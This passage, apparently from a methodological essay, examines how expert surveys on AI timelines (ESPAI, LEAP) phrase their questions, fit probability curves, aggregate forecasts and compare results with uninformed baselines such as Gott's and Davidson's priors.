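A related effect appears in estimates of quantities that can be looked up. Winman, Hansson and Juslin reported in 2004 that people who name a range for a quantity they don't know make it much too narrow. For example, when people give a range that they are 90% certain contains a country's population, the true figure lies outside it far more than 10% of the time. Most of this overconfidence disappeared when the experimenters supplied the range and asked how likely it was to contain the answer.

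One explanation is that people call to mind a few similar cases and treat them as if they were all the cases there are. Suppose someone remembers $n$ comparable countries, drawn at random. The range from the smallest to the largest covers, on average, a share

$$\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

of all the possibilities. With four countries in mind that is 60%, although the range may feel as though it covers nearly everything. Judging a given range is a different use of the same four memories. The share of them that falls inside it will be rough, but on average it will be right.

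A researcher asked for dates may likewise imagine a few routes to HLMI and miss the slow ones. Her range would then be too narrow, with the 10% year too late and the 90% year too early. This fits the top of the table badly, because people who named the year put the 10% point at 5 years, earlier than the 10 years implied by the other form, when a narrow range would have made it later. It fits the bottom better, since a 90% chance within 50 years looks overconfident beside a 50% chance within 40. Narrow ranges may be part of the explanation, but they don't explain why the whole curve moves.

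The years listed in the question may themselves influence the answers. Respondents could take a list of 10, 20 and 40 years as the organisers' idea of a sensible span, and those without a view might assign the three years a low, a middling and an even chance. This can't fully explain the answers, because respondents given 10, 20 and 50 years for FAOL gave median chances of 0%, 2% and 10%. A designer could measure the influence by randomly showing some people 5, 10 and 20 years and others 20, 50 and 100, then comparing the two groups' answers for 20 years.

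The form of the question may also affect how respondents express doubt. A respondent who isn't sure that HLMI will ever arrive can enter low probabilities in the fixed-years form. In the other form, she has to write a number of years beside "50%", and she may choose 20 or 30 because those numbers come to mind easily.

The 17-year difference between the two forms of the question is larger than the 13-year shift in the HLMI date between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. A reader who compares one survey's fixed-years date with another's fixed-probabilities date could therefore mistake an effect of wording for a large change of opinion. ESPAI avoids this in its own series by splitting respondents evenly between the two forms each time and combining the results. The drop after 2022 doesn't depend on the split either, since the slower form alone gave 34 years in 2023, which is still less than the 37 years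 that both forms combined gave in 2022.

### Every task and all occupations

The gap between HLMI and FAOL, 69 years in 2023 and 56 in 2024, is a second wording effect, at least to the extent that the two describe the same event. In 2023, 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about FAOL, again assigned at random. The gap appears in both forms of the question. When people were asked how likely each was within 20 years, the median answer was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. Those asked when the chance would reach 50% put HLMI 20 years away and FAOL 70. The gap therefore can't come from the form of the question or from curve fitting.

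The wording is one possible explanation. "Task" suggests a short assignment, while "occupation" brings to mind years of training, dealing with colleagues and responsibility for mistakes. Answers about single jobs provide some evidence for this. Respondents as a group dated the full automation of surgeons, and of AI researchers, later than HLMI. So even before they were asked about all occupations, they placed the automation of a single job after the point at which machines beat people at every task.

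The order of the questions may also help explain the gap between the FAOL and HLMI dates. Respondents in the FAOL group began by dating the automation of four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher). They then thought of an existing job that would be among the last to be automated, and dated that too. The date they gave next, for FAOL, couldn't sensibly be earlier than any of these. Respondents in the HLMI group were not asked about these jobs first.

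The preparation could have improved the answers. If ten hard jobs each have an independent 90% chance of being automatable by 2060, the chance that all ten will be is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. Real jobs aren't independent, because one advance in AI helps with many of them, so the chance is between 35% and 90%. Estimating a date for HLMI requires the same reasoning about thousands of tasks, but someone who pictures only a typical task will skip it and give too early a date.

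It could also have made them worse, since a person who has just tried to think of the hardest job may exaggerate how hard it is. The largest group, with 91 suggestions, was computing and mathematical work, which most of the respondents do. People know the difficulties of their own job in more detail than those of other jobs.

The FAOL date seems to follow the date for the last job. Among respondents who named years, the average for FAOL, excluding extreme answers, fell by 38 years between 2022 and 2023, and the average for the last job fell by 32. The averages for truck drivers and retail salespeople moved by less than four years. The two large falls have margins of error of more than 20 years either way, though.

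A third difference is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Wars and bans can therefore delay FAOL but not HLMI. Adamczewski's figures make it possible to work out how much this could explain. In 2023 the HLMI curve reached 50% in 2047, while the FAOL curve had only reached 20% by 2051. Suppose that the two milestones are the same event and that the condition is the only reason for the gap. If $q$ is the chance that a disruption prevents the event by 2051, then

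$$0.2 \geq 0.5\,(1-q), \qquad \text{so} \qquad q \geq 0.6.$$

The condition could account for the 69-year difference only if respondents thought it more likely than not that some disaster or prohibition will hold AI back for the next three decades. A few may think so, but hardly enough to move the group's date that far, so the condition can only be a minor cause.

Grace and colleagues also estimated a date without asking about tasks or occupations. They asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it, and projected the same pace forward. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This slightly favours the earlier date. But each projection covers only one area, such as speech recognition or computer vision, and neither milestone is complete until the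 slowest area reaches human level.

ESPAI has enough respondents to separate the causes. It could use eight versions of the question, covering every combination of "tasks" or "occupations", with or without asking about single jobs first, and with or without the condition about disruption. The 2,488 people who answered about either milestone in 2023 would have made eight groups of about 310. AI Impacts already tests questions by having people take the survey while saying aloud what they think each one means. A few such sessions would be an easier first step and might show what people think of when they read "all occupations".

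### Leaving room for "never"

Someone who gives HLMI only a 40% chance of ever arriving has no year to write beside "50%". If the form doesn't tell her what to do, she can invent a distant year, type "never" or leave a blank. ESPAI keeps an invented year unchanged, records "never" as 100 million years, and discards the whole answer if any part is blank, as it did with 568 answers in 2023.

That substitute doesn't distort the curves, but it badly distorts a simple average. When asked when FAOL would have a 50% chance of happening, respondents gave an average answer of 784,000 years away and a median of 70. A single "never" among roughly 390 respondents adds about 256,000 years to the average, so three people are enough to account for the result. Others may have held the same view but not thought to enter it.

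LEAP deals with this problem by first asking experts for the chance that the panel will recognise AGI before 2100, and then for the year if it does. The median answer to the first part was 80%. For the second, the median forecast gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The institute's heading for this result mentions "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", and a hurried reader will conclude that experts give AGI an even chance by then. But that forecast assumes AGI will be recognised before 2100, so the overall chance by 2050 is lower.

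They don't, because the 2050 applies only to the futures in which AGI arrives this century. To get the plain probability for any year, multiply by the chance that it arrives at all:

$$P(T \le t) = P(T < 2100) \times P(T \le t \mid T < 2100).$$

| Year | Chance by then, if it happens before 2100 | Plain chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

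The plain chance of AGI reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches $0.5/0.8$, or 62.5%. The conditional chance is 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so a straight line between them reaches 62.5% in about 2057. The superforecasters' 2047 needs the same correction. They also gave an 80% chance of AGI this century, so their plain chance of AGI by 2047 is about 40%.

The correction depends heavily on the first answer. If the median expert had said 90%, the date would be about 2053, and at 70% it would be about 2063. If the answer had been below 50%, there would be no median year before 2100, however early the dates in the second answer.

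Multiplying a group's medians gives only an approximate result, because the person with the median probability may not be the person with the median year. For example, three panelists might put the chance of AGI this century at 95%, 80% and 50%, and the chance of seeing it by 2050, if it comes this century, at 50%, 90% and 30% respectively. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. However, the panelists' overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 48%, 72% and 15%, so the median is 48%. If the first and third panelists swapped their second answers, the two medians would stay the same, but the median overall chance would be 29%. The institute has each panelist's answers, so it can avoid this error by multiplying the two numbers for each person and then taking the median. Readers with only the published medians have to treat 2057 as a rough figure.

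### Choices for the designer

Someone planning a survey on the accountant test from the previous section could invite an open list of authors or a selected panel. The list is easy to defend against charges of favouritism, and another team can repeat it. A panel can include people who no longer publish, such as staff at the leading AI companies, as well as practising accountants. But its result depends on who selects the members, and a critic can say that a different panel would have given a different date. Inviting both groups and reporting their answers separately takes more work but shows whether the choice of respondents changes the date.

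A survey can spend its budget on recruiting more respondents or on getting a higher response rate from a smaller sample. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) put ESPAI's payments to respondents in 2023 at about $138,000 and suggested instead inviting 4,000 people at random and paying those who reply perhaps $100 each. If 35% replied, this would cost about the same and yield 1,400 answers. The margin of error on a percentage would grow from about 1.9 points to 2.6, which is a small loss compared with the benefit of cutting the share of invited people who don't reply from 85% to 65%. Nobody knows whether $100 would raise the response rate that much, but an inexpensive pilot like the one ESPAI ran could test it. The smaller sample would also hurt a survey that divides its respondents among dozens of questions. ESPAI had about 250 estimates for each of its 39 tasks, and would have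 had about 125.

The experiments on ranges support giving respondents fixed years and asking for a probability for each. Respondents can then express doubt without typing "never", and the organisers can score each probability when its year arrives. However, the years have to cover the period in which respondents think the milestone could arrive. ESPAI's longest horizon for FAOL was 50 years, at which the median chance was still only 10%, so any 50% date from that form depends on how the analyst extends the curve. Letting respondents name the years avoids this and yields a date directly, but their ranges may be too narrow. A one-off survey could reasonably use fixed years alone, but a long series should keep its original mix of the two forms, even if that preserves old mistakes. ESPAI, for example, still uses a 40-year horizon for HLMI and 50 years for everything else because of a slip in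 an early round.

Asking about fixed years suits the accountant test because the organisers stop testing in 2045. They could ask for the chance that a system passes by December 2028, 2032, 2038 and 2045. Subtracting the 2045 answer from 100% gives the combined chance of "later" and "never". Any assumption about wars or bans should appear in every version of the question or in none. If the survey also asks about single parts of the job, such as payroll or tax returns, those questions should come after the main one, or before it for a random half of the respondents so that the organisers can measure how much the order shifts the date.

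## Turning thousands of answers into one year

The four questions about the accountant test would give its organisers four probabilities per person and no date. ESPAI's analysts had similar data for HLMI in 2023, with 1,714 sets of three points. Some respondents gave probabilities for given years, and others gave years for given probabilities. To get "2047" from these, the analysts drew a curve for each respondent, combined the curves into one, and found the year at which the combined curve reaches 50%.

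An analyst who cares about only one question, asked in one form, can report the raw answers without fitting curves. She needs curves to compare or combine answers. "Within 20 years" meant by 2042 to respondents in 2022 and by 2043 to those a year later. The HLMI and FAOL groups were also asked about different time horizons. And she can't average the probability one person gives for 2043 with the year by which another person sees a 50% chance.

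### Fitting a curve to three points

Grace and colleagues used the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero on the day of the survey and climb towards 100%. Each curve has a shape $k$, which governs how the rise begins, and a scale $\theta$, which stretches it along the time axis. After $t$ years its height is

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k)} \int_0^{t/\theta} x^{k-1} e^{-x}\,dx,$$

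where $\Gamma(k)$ is a constant that makes the curve level off at exactly 100%. For each respondent, a computer searches for the $k$ and $\theta$ that bring the curve closest to the three points.

Sometimes a gamma curve fits a person's answers very well. Someone who gives the median HLMI answers from 2023 puts the 10%, 50% and 90% points at 5, 20 and 50 years. A curve with $k = 1.5$ and $\theta = 17$ reaches those probabilities at 5, 20 and 53 years.

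A curve with two adjustable numbers can generally pass through only two points. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the 2016 round, the median answers for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) were 50, 100 and 200 years. The gamma curve that passes through the first two points ($k = 4.5$, $\theta = 24$) reaches 90% after 176 years and 95% by year 200. A respondent who gave those answers saw a one-in-ten chance that full automation would take longer than 200 years, but the curve lowers that chance to about one in twenty.

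In his 2024 reanalysis for AI Impacts, Tom Adamczewski found much worse cases. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve had more than 99.98% there, so odds of 9 to 1 had become odds of about 7,000 to 1. He traced such failures to the way the original analysis measured closeness, which was to add up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities $p_i$ and the fitted ones $\hat{p}_i$. On that measure, turning 90% into 99.98% is no worse than turning 50% into 60%. He preferred the log loss,

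$$L = -\sum_i \left[\, p_i \log \hat{p}_i + (1-p_i)\log(1-\hat{p}_i) \,\right],$$

which penalises the first error more than 25 times as heavily as the second. By his informal estimate, squared gaps produced extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the answers he examined.

A commenter on *Survey of 2 778 AI authors six parts in pictures* asked why the team didn't use a curve with three adjustable numbers, and wanted to see how much the choice of curve mattered. Adamczewski tried one, the generalised gamma, but it could not match every set of three points. He then designed curves that always pass through all three. His method is proprietary, but he published the fitted curves.

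After all this repair work, the combined result hardly moved. Neither the log loss nor the exact curves made much difference, and nor did the Weibull distribution, another standard family. Adamczewski says he doesn't fully understand why. Most of the original fits were acceptable, which must be part of it. Another part may be that the analysts combine the heights of the curves rather than their 50% years. Take someone who gives FAOL a 2% chance within 20 years and a 10% chance within 50, the median answers in 2023. Three standard families of curve can pass through those two points:

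| Curve through the same two points | Years until 50% | Chance by 2110 |
|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 142 | 25% |
| Gamma | about 160 | 24% |
| Log-normal | 229 | 21% |

This person's 50% year varies by up to 87 years depending on which curve the analyst fits, so a report on her alone would depend almost entirely on that choice. When the analyst averages respondents' probabilities for 2110 instead, the same choice changes her contribution by only four percentage points.

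### Three rules for combining forecasts

ESPAI's rule for the second step is the plain average. For each year, the analysts add up the heights of all $n$ curves and divide by the number of respondents:

$$\bar{F}(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t).$$

They could instead take the median height, or average the odds. Suppose three respondents give a milestone a 1%, a 10% and a 90% chance by the same year. The mean is 34% and the median is 10%. The geometric mean of odds needs a little more work. The three sets of odds are 1/99, 1/9 and 9, their product is 1/99, and the cube root of that is 0.216, which converts back to a probability of

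$$\frac{0.216}{1 + 0.216} \approx 18\%.$$

So three people have given their honest opinions, and the group's forecast is 10%, 18% or 34%, depending on the arithmetic. Making one answer more extreme brings out what each rule assumes:

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10%, 90% | 34% | 10% | 18% |
| 0.01%, 10%, 90% | 33% | 10% | 4% |
| 1%, 10%, 99.9% | 37% | 10% | 51% |

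The mean barely changes if someone answers one in ten thousand instead of one in a hundred. Taking the mean treats the group as if one randomly chosen member were right, so disagreement between people becomes uncertainty in the combined curve. A single confident optimist can therefore keep the mean high, however low the sceptics' estimates are.

An extreme answer affects the median only through which side of the middle it falls on. That is sensible if extreme answers are mostly careless, but it wastes information if they aren't. The median also depends heavily on whoever is in the middle. If the second respondent moved from 10% to 40%, the median would rise by 30 points and the mean by 10.

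The geometric mean of odds treats extreme answers as if people meant them literally. Someone who says 0.01% is claiming to know much more than someone who says 1%, and her answer moves the result further. That extra influence may not be deserved. In a discussion of the reanalysis, a commenter on *Experts AI timelines are longer than you have been told* assumed that people who gave automation a 100% chance were overconfident, since they were unlikely to have written 100% if they meant 90%. Some of the certainty also comes from the fitted curve. The person who answered 5, 20 and 50 years for HLMI wasn't asked about 2103, but her gamma curve implies about a 98% chance of HLMI by then.

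The geometric mean of odds doesn't work for ESPAI. A single respondent at 0% makes the group's result 0%, a single respondent at 100% makes it 100%, and having both makes it undefined. Many respondents entered 0% or 100%, and many more have curves with values that a computer can't distinguish from 0% or 100%. Computers also store tiny numbers more precisely than numbers just below one, so they round a very high probability to 100% sooner than they round an equally extreme low one to 0%. The method works better with forecasters who avoid the ends of the scale. Atkinson, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, applied it to gamma curves fitted to a separate set of AGI forecasts and got a 50% year of 2043, with results "pretty similar" to the earlier ones.

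Adamczewski tried to fix the rule by limiting extreme probabilities, for instance by raising those below 1% to 1% and lowering those above 99% to 99%, but the result depends heavily on where the analyst sets the limits. With limits at 10% and 90%, the geometric mean of odds roughly reproduces ESPAI's plain average. The same happens in the three-person example, where raising the 1% to 10% lifts the geometric mean from 18% to 32%, close to the plain average of 34%. In effect, plain averaging treats anyone who is more than 90% sure as if they were only 90% sure. Adamczewski found this odd in a survey that asks half its respondents to name the years for 10% and 90%.

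### Why averaging the years fails

If the dates themselves are averaged, a few very late answers pull the average much later, as the answers of "never" did for FAOL. Early answers can't balance them, because a date can't be earlier than the survey but can be any distance after it. When Grace and colleagues tested whether the years people named had changed since 2022, they used Yuen's test, which drops the largest and smallest values before comparing averages.

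The median of the years does work, and it gives the same result as the median of the probabilities. Adamczewski suspected this was a theorem but had not tried to write a proof. There is a short one for any odd number of respondents. A person's curve has reached 50% by 2073 if and only if their 50% year is 2073 or earlier. So the median probability for 2073 is at least 50% exactly when more than half the respondents have 50% years of 2073 or earlier. That is also exactly when the median of those years is 2073 or earlier. The same holds for 20%, 80% or any other level. With an even number of respondents, the two results can differ slightly because the median is then the midpoint between the two middle values.

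Surveys have used different rules to calculate a 50% year. Müller and Bostrom gave the median respondent's answer, whereas ESPAI's date comes from an average of respondents' curves. In the 2023 data, the two rules give dates for HLMI about three years apart. Among respondents who named years, the median answer was 20 years, while the average of their curves reached 50% after 17. The same set of answers has also been published with two different dates. Grace and colleagues give 2061 for HLMI in the 2016 round, while *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the write-up of Baobao Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, gives 2058 for the same round. The difference probably comes from how the answers were processed.

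### The reanalysis beside the original curves

Adamczewski chose the median as his rule, pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers, and used the curves that pass through all three points. His combined curve for 2023 compares with the originals as follows:

| Curve | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Original FAOL, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

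The original FAOL curve really does reach 80% in 2843. It takes 59 years to climb from 20% to 50% and another 733 to reach 80%. Its 50% year here is 2110, while Grace and colleagues published 2116. Neither account explains the six-year difference, but the curve is so flat there that a shift of two or three percentage points would be enough to cause it.

In the last column, pooling the two groups gives an 80% year of 2103, which is earlier than either group's own. Pooling alone can't do that, so the change of rule must have. Averaging the two original curves with equal weight gives 65% for 2110, halfway between 80% and 50%, so the average doesn't reach 80% until long after that. The two rules differ in the opposite direction in the early years. The same average is at least 35% in 2051, when the median curve has only just passed 20%.

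Adamczewski found that the median curve starts below the mean curve, crosses it and finishes above it for HLMI, FAOL and all four single jobs in the survey. The median curve therefore suggests more certainty about the date, but it isn't clear that this certainty is justified. Part of the mean curve's width comes from real disagreement among respondents, and the median leaves out much of that disagreement.

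He rates his confidence that the median improves on the mean as "very low", and picked the median mainly because it gives the same answer whether he combines years or probabilities. He is highly confident in the better-fitting curves, but they barely affect the numbers. The dates 2048 and 2103 therefore depend on choosing the median over the mean, which he regards as close to a toss-up.

The reanalysis has at least made such decisions easy to test. The earlier calculations were in a set of notebooks that someone had to run by hand in an undocumented order. Adamczewski's replacement code is open, so anyone can change a setting and run it again. AI Impacts recommended both the report and the code in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

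### Two camps on full automation

Adamczewski also plotted how respondents' probabilities were distributed in particular years, and the FAOL plots show why the original curve has a strange shape. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority of respondents have probabilities close to zero, and a minority with high probabilities pulls the average up. The typed answers are skewed in the same way. The median respondent gave FAOL a 10% chance within 50 years, but the mean was 25%.

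For 2080 and 2100, the respondents' answers split into one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%, with few in between. The average is approaching 50% in those years. If half of a group gives FAOL a 2% chance by 2110 and the other half gives it 98%, the average is 50% and the headline year is 2110, even though everyone in the group is nearly certain that FAOL will or won't have arrived by then.

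By 2500 most respondents are close to certain, but a sizeable minority still gives low probabilities. An average can't be as high as 80% while more than a fifth of the group stays near zero, so the original curve doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

The median can also mislead when a group is divided, because a few people can change it greatly. Suppose that for some year 380 of the 774 FAOL respondents give a probability near 0% and 394 give one near 100%. The median is then near 100%. If eight people moved from the high group to the low one, the median would drop to near 0%, while the average would fall by only about one percentage point.

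The clusters could arise even without two schools of thought. The times given for FAOL to reach 10%, 50% and 90% probability were 10, 20 and 35 years at the 15th percentile of answers, and 100, 200 and 500 years at the 85th. Someone with the first set of answers is almost certain of FAOL by 2100, and someone with the second gives it less than 10%. If each person's range of dates is narrow compared with the differences between people, most people will give a probability near 0% or 100% for any year between their dates, even if the dates are spread quite evenly. The form of the question adds to the split, because people who are given years and asked for probabilities put FAOL much later than people who are given probabilities and asked for years. The HLMI answers are also lopsided but don't form two clear clusters in any year.

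### A narrow band around a wide spread

The published plots of the original curves have a shaded band, labelled as a 95% confidence interval. The band shows how precisely the survey estimates the average curve, not the range in which 95% of the experts fall. Analysts draw such bands using a method called the bootstrap. They pick respondents at random from the sample, allowing repeats, until they have a new sample of the same size, and calculate its average curve. They repeat this many times, and the band covers the middle 95% of those averages.

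With this many respondents the band has to be narrow, however much they disagree. Probabilities lie between 0% and 100%, so their standard deviation can't exceed 50 percentage points, and it reaches 50 only when half the group says 0% and the other half 100%. For the 1,714 HLMI respondents the band can then extend no further than about

$$1.96 \times \frac{50}{\sqrt{1714}} \approx 2.4$$

percentage points on either side of the average. For the 774 FAOL respondents the limit is 3.5 points. Two completely opposed camps would still produce a thin, reassuring ribbon.

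Grace and colleagues warn in a caption that their band for 2023 is thinner than the one for 2022 because the sample was larger, not because respondents' predictions converged. The band also leaves out any error that a larger sample can't reduce, such as the effect of who replied.

The spread of opinion is far wider. In Adamczewski's pooled data, a quarter of respondents gave automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. For 2103, the middle half of the individual curves ranges from 25% to 100%. He plotted the middle half because wider bands were hardly informative. A band containing 95% of the curves would have covered almost the entire plot.

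### One figure or two

Adamczewski pooled HLMI and FAOL because he considers them two wordings of one question. If he is right, the two dates differ only because respondents were randomly assigned different wordings, and it makes little sense to publish both. He also wanted to make it harder to read the results selectively.

His best argument is that Grace and colleagues are inconsistent. They keep HLMI and FAOL apart, but they pool people who gave probabilities for set years with people who named years for set probabilities, even though the two groups' HLMI dates were 17 years apart. Anyone who objects in principle to averaging over a wording effect would have to separate those groups too, which would give four headline dates for the 2023 survey instead of two.

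However, respondents may have understood the two wordings differently. If some FAOL respondents were thinking about professions and responsibility while HLMI respondents were thinking about short tasks, 2073 is not a forecast of either event. Or one wording may elicit better thinking than the other, in which case pooling mixes better answers with worse ones. Adamczewski grants in a footnote that a purist could go further and call the experts' opinion "undefined or unstable" when wording changes it this much. He replies that combining partly similar things is a normal part of science.

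The combined date also depends on how much weight each question gets. More than twice as many people answered about HLMI as about FAOL, so pooling the answers would have given HLMI 69% of the weight. He resampled the FAOL answers to give the two questions equal weight. That is the obvious choice if one has no view about which question is better, but the data don't require it, and adding a third wording to the survey would change the date even if nobody's opinion had changed.

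The pooled figure is a fair estimate of what a typical respondent says when the question's wording is chosen at random. It is much weaker as a forecast of an event, because its middle date depends on blending two groups whose own 50% years are more than 60 years apart. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence in pooling and wants the separate results to remain available. The 2024 results, as reported in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), give separate dates again.

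## What an answer looks like when the respondent does not know

The image-compression researcher's uninformed answer of 2098 for FAOL looks the same as the roboticist's considered one. An uninformed baseline is meant to help readers recognize answers like his. It is the probability curve of someone who knows almost nothing about a milestone except that AI hasn't reached it yet. Two such curves are easy to calculate, and both are much wider than the typical answers about FAOL.

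### The same chance every year

Someone with no idea about timing might think that AI is as likely to reach the milestone in one year as in any other, provided that it hasn't done so already. If the rate is $\lambda$ per year, the chance of arrival within $t$ years is

$$F(t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}.$$

This constant-chance curve reaches 10% after $0.105/\lambda$ years, 50% after $0.693/\lambda$ and 90% after $2.303/\lambda$. These times are in the ratio 0.15 : 1 : 3.3 for any rate $\lambda$. A respondent who assumes a constant chance and puts the 50% mark 20 years away should put the 10% mark 3 years away and the 90% mark 66 years away.

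A 50% mark at 20 years implies a chance of about 3.4% a year, and someone who knew nothing would have no reason to prefer that rate to 0.3%. The curve's shape also doesn't prove ignorance. A physicist who knows an atom's half-life exactly will give three dates in the same ratio, because the atom is equally likely to decay at any moment. A constant yearly chance implies that decades of research have brought the milestone no closer, which few AI researchers believe. Those who see steady progress should give narrower ranges.

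### Seventy years without success

Someone who doesn't know the rate can still learn a little from the failure so far. Suppose she starts out thinking that every rate is equally plausible. A search with rate $\lambda$ has a chance of $e^{-\lambda n}$ of failing for $n$ years, so a long failure makes high rates unlikely. Averaging over all the rates, weighted by how well each fits the failure, gives the chance of $t$ more years without success:

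$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, n e^{-\lambda n}\, d\lambda = \frac{n}{n+t}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad F(t) = \frac{t}{n+t}.$$

Most accounts date the start of AI research to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so $n$ is 70 in 2026. This elapsed-time curve reaches 10% in about 2034, 50% in 2096 and 90% only after 630 years. The tail is long because seventy years of failure are also consistent with a success rate so low that success would take thousands of years.

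The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the same formula by a different route in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). He assumed nothing is special about the moment when you observe something. You are then as likely to be in the first half of its lifetime as in the second, so it has a 50% chance of lasting at least as long again. By the same reasoning, it has a 95% chance of lasting for a further 1/39 to 39 times its present age. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (2007), Gott checked this range against the 313 heads of state and government in power on the day his 1993 paper appeared. It was right for 295 and wrong for 17, with one case still open.

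The physicist Carlton Caves argues in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008) that such tests prove little. In any large group picked without regard to age, about half the members will be in the first half of their lives, but that doesn't help you predict how long a single member will live if you know its age. In 1999 Caves listed 24 dogs belonging to his colleagues. For each of the six that were over ten years old, he offered to bet Gott $1,000 that the dog would not live to twice its age, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. By Gott's rule, each dog had an even chance of living that long. Caves would have won all six bets, but Gott declined them, saying that his formula applies to a random dog and that the oldest ones are special by definition.

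Caves's argument is more convincing, since anyone who knows that a dog is twelve also knows that dogs rarely reach twenty-four. But he accepts the formula when nobody can identify a relevant time scale. The formula is therefore a poor way to forecast AI but a reasonable way to represent ignorance about it. A researcher who knows how fast computing power is growing, and thinks that this growth determines progress, has a time scale and therefore a reason to depart from the curve.

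The years that the formula gives depend heavily on its assumptions. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956. Each year she heard only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had built AGI, which Davidson defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Laplace's rule of succession, which is almost the same as $t/(n+t)$, gave her a 20% chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036. Davidson thought this was too high because the rule also implies that in 1956 AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance in the first ten. Even in isolation, she would know that ambitious research projects rarely succeed so fast.

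If the chance in the first year was 1 in $N$ instead, the formula becomes

$$F(t) = \frac{t}{n + t + N - 1},$$

as though researchers had already failed for $N-1$ years before 1956. Davidson's central guess is $N = 300$, which gives a 4% chance by 2036. Starting from 2026, it puts the 10% mark in 2067 and the 50% mark in 2395. A single guess about what a sensible person would have believed in 1956 therefore delays the median year by three centuries. Davidson also tried counting researchers' working years or computing power instead of calendar years. Both were growing fast, so the chance by 2036 rose two- to fourfold. Weighing the different versions, he settled on 8%, though other inputs that he found plausible gave anything from 1% to 18%.

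A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of Davidson's model, rejected the idea of a "first trial" at AGI with a sensible probability. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* thought the baseline should be earlier, because more people ask about AI dates as the event gets closer. If their number keeps doubling, half of all the people who ever ask will do so within one doubling time of the event. Davidson calls his model's constant chance of success unrealistic. He compared the model with ones in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave a much lower chance at first, but after a few decades the two approaches agreed to within a factor of two.

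The formula also gives the same year for every milestone that researchers have pursued since 1956, so it would put the accountant test in 2096 along with FAOL. Anyone who thinks the accountant test will come first already knows something about the milestones. The year is therefore of little use, but the ratio of the three marks is more robust, because it stays at 0.11 : 1 : 9 when the start date or $N$ changes.

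### The raw answers of 2023

The table sets the median answers to ESPAI's fixed-probabilities questions in 2023 beside the baselines, calculated as of the same year.

| | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, median answers | 5 | 20 | 50 | 0.25 : 1 : 2.5 |
| Constant chance, same 50% mark | 3 | 20 | 66 | 0.15 : 1 : 3.3 |
| FAOL, median answers | 40 | 70 | 100 | 0.57 : 1 : 1.4 |
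| Constant chance, same 50% mark | 11 | 70 | 233 | 0.15 : 1 : 3.3 |
| Elapsed time since 1956 | 7 | 67 | 603 | 0.11 : 1 : 9 |

The HLMI answers are close to the constant-chance curve, which fits two explanations. Respondents may have believed that the decisive advance could come in any year, or they may have had no view and entered 5, 20 and 50 because those numbers come easily.

Of the FAOL answers, only the 50% mark looks like the answer of someone who does not know. It is 70 years away, a figure that someone could get from knowing only the age of the field. That person would put the 10% mark at 7 years and the 90% mark at 603, but in the FAOL answers they are at 40 and 100. A respondent who gave all three FAOL answers would be 80% sure that FAOL will arrive between 2063 and 2123.

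She could have good reasons for such confidence. Suppose that FAOL requires eight more breakthroughs, and that each takes nine years on average but can come at any time once the previous one is in place. FAOL then has a 10% chance of arriving within 42 years, a 50% chance within 69 and a 90% chance within 106. To defend 40, 70 and 100 in this way, she would need to know roughly how many breakthroughs are missing and that no single advance will supply several of them. She may instead have picked a year that felt far away, then added and subtracted 30 years. The even spacing makes this plausible, because an invention can be centuries late but can't arrive before the survey, so a considered forecast would usually have a longer gap after the median than before it.

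However, these are medians of three separate questions, and it's possible that nobody gave all three answers. Three imaginary respondents show how misleading this can be:

| Respondent | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| B | 40 | 200 | 1,000 |
| C | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Median of each column | 40 | 70 | 100 |

A and B are both very uncertain, with 90% marks at least 20 times as far away as their 10% marks, yet the medians make the group look confident. The individual answers are public, so an analyst can divide each person's 90% time by their 10% time. This ratio is 22 for the constant-chance curve and 81 for the elapsed-time curve, but only 10 for the HLMI medians and 2.5 for the FAOL medians. A plot of the individual ratios would show how many people gave ranges that narrow.

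The combined FAOL curve reaches 10% after 14 years and 50% after 93, a ratio of 0.15, which is what a constant chance each year would produce. Much of the curve's width comes from disagreement between respondents, so we can't use it to tell whether individual answers follow that pattern.

### Round numbers and "fifty-fifty"

All six median answers and the FAOL answers at the 85th percentile are round numbers. *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (Manski and Molinari, 2010) found strong evidence of rounding in the Health and Retirement Study, a survey in which older Americans give the percentage chance of future events. An answer of "50" may mean 49 to 51 from one person and anything from 25 to 75 from another.

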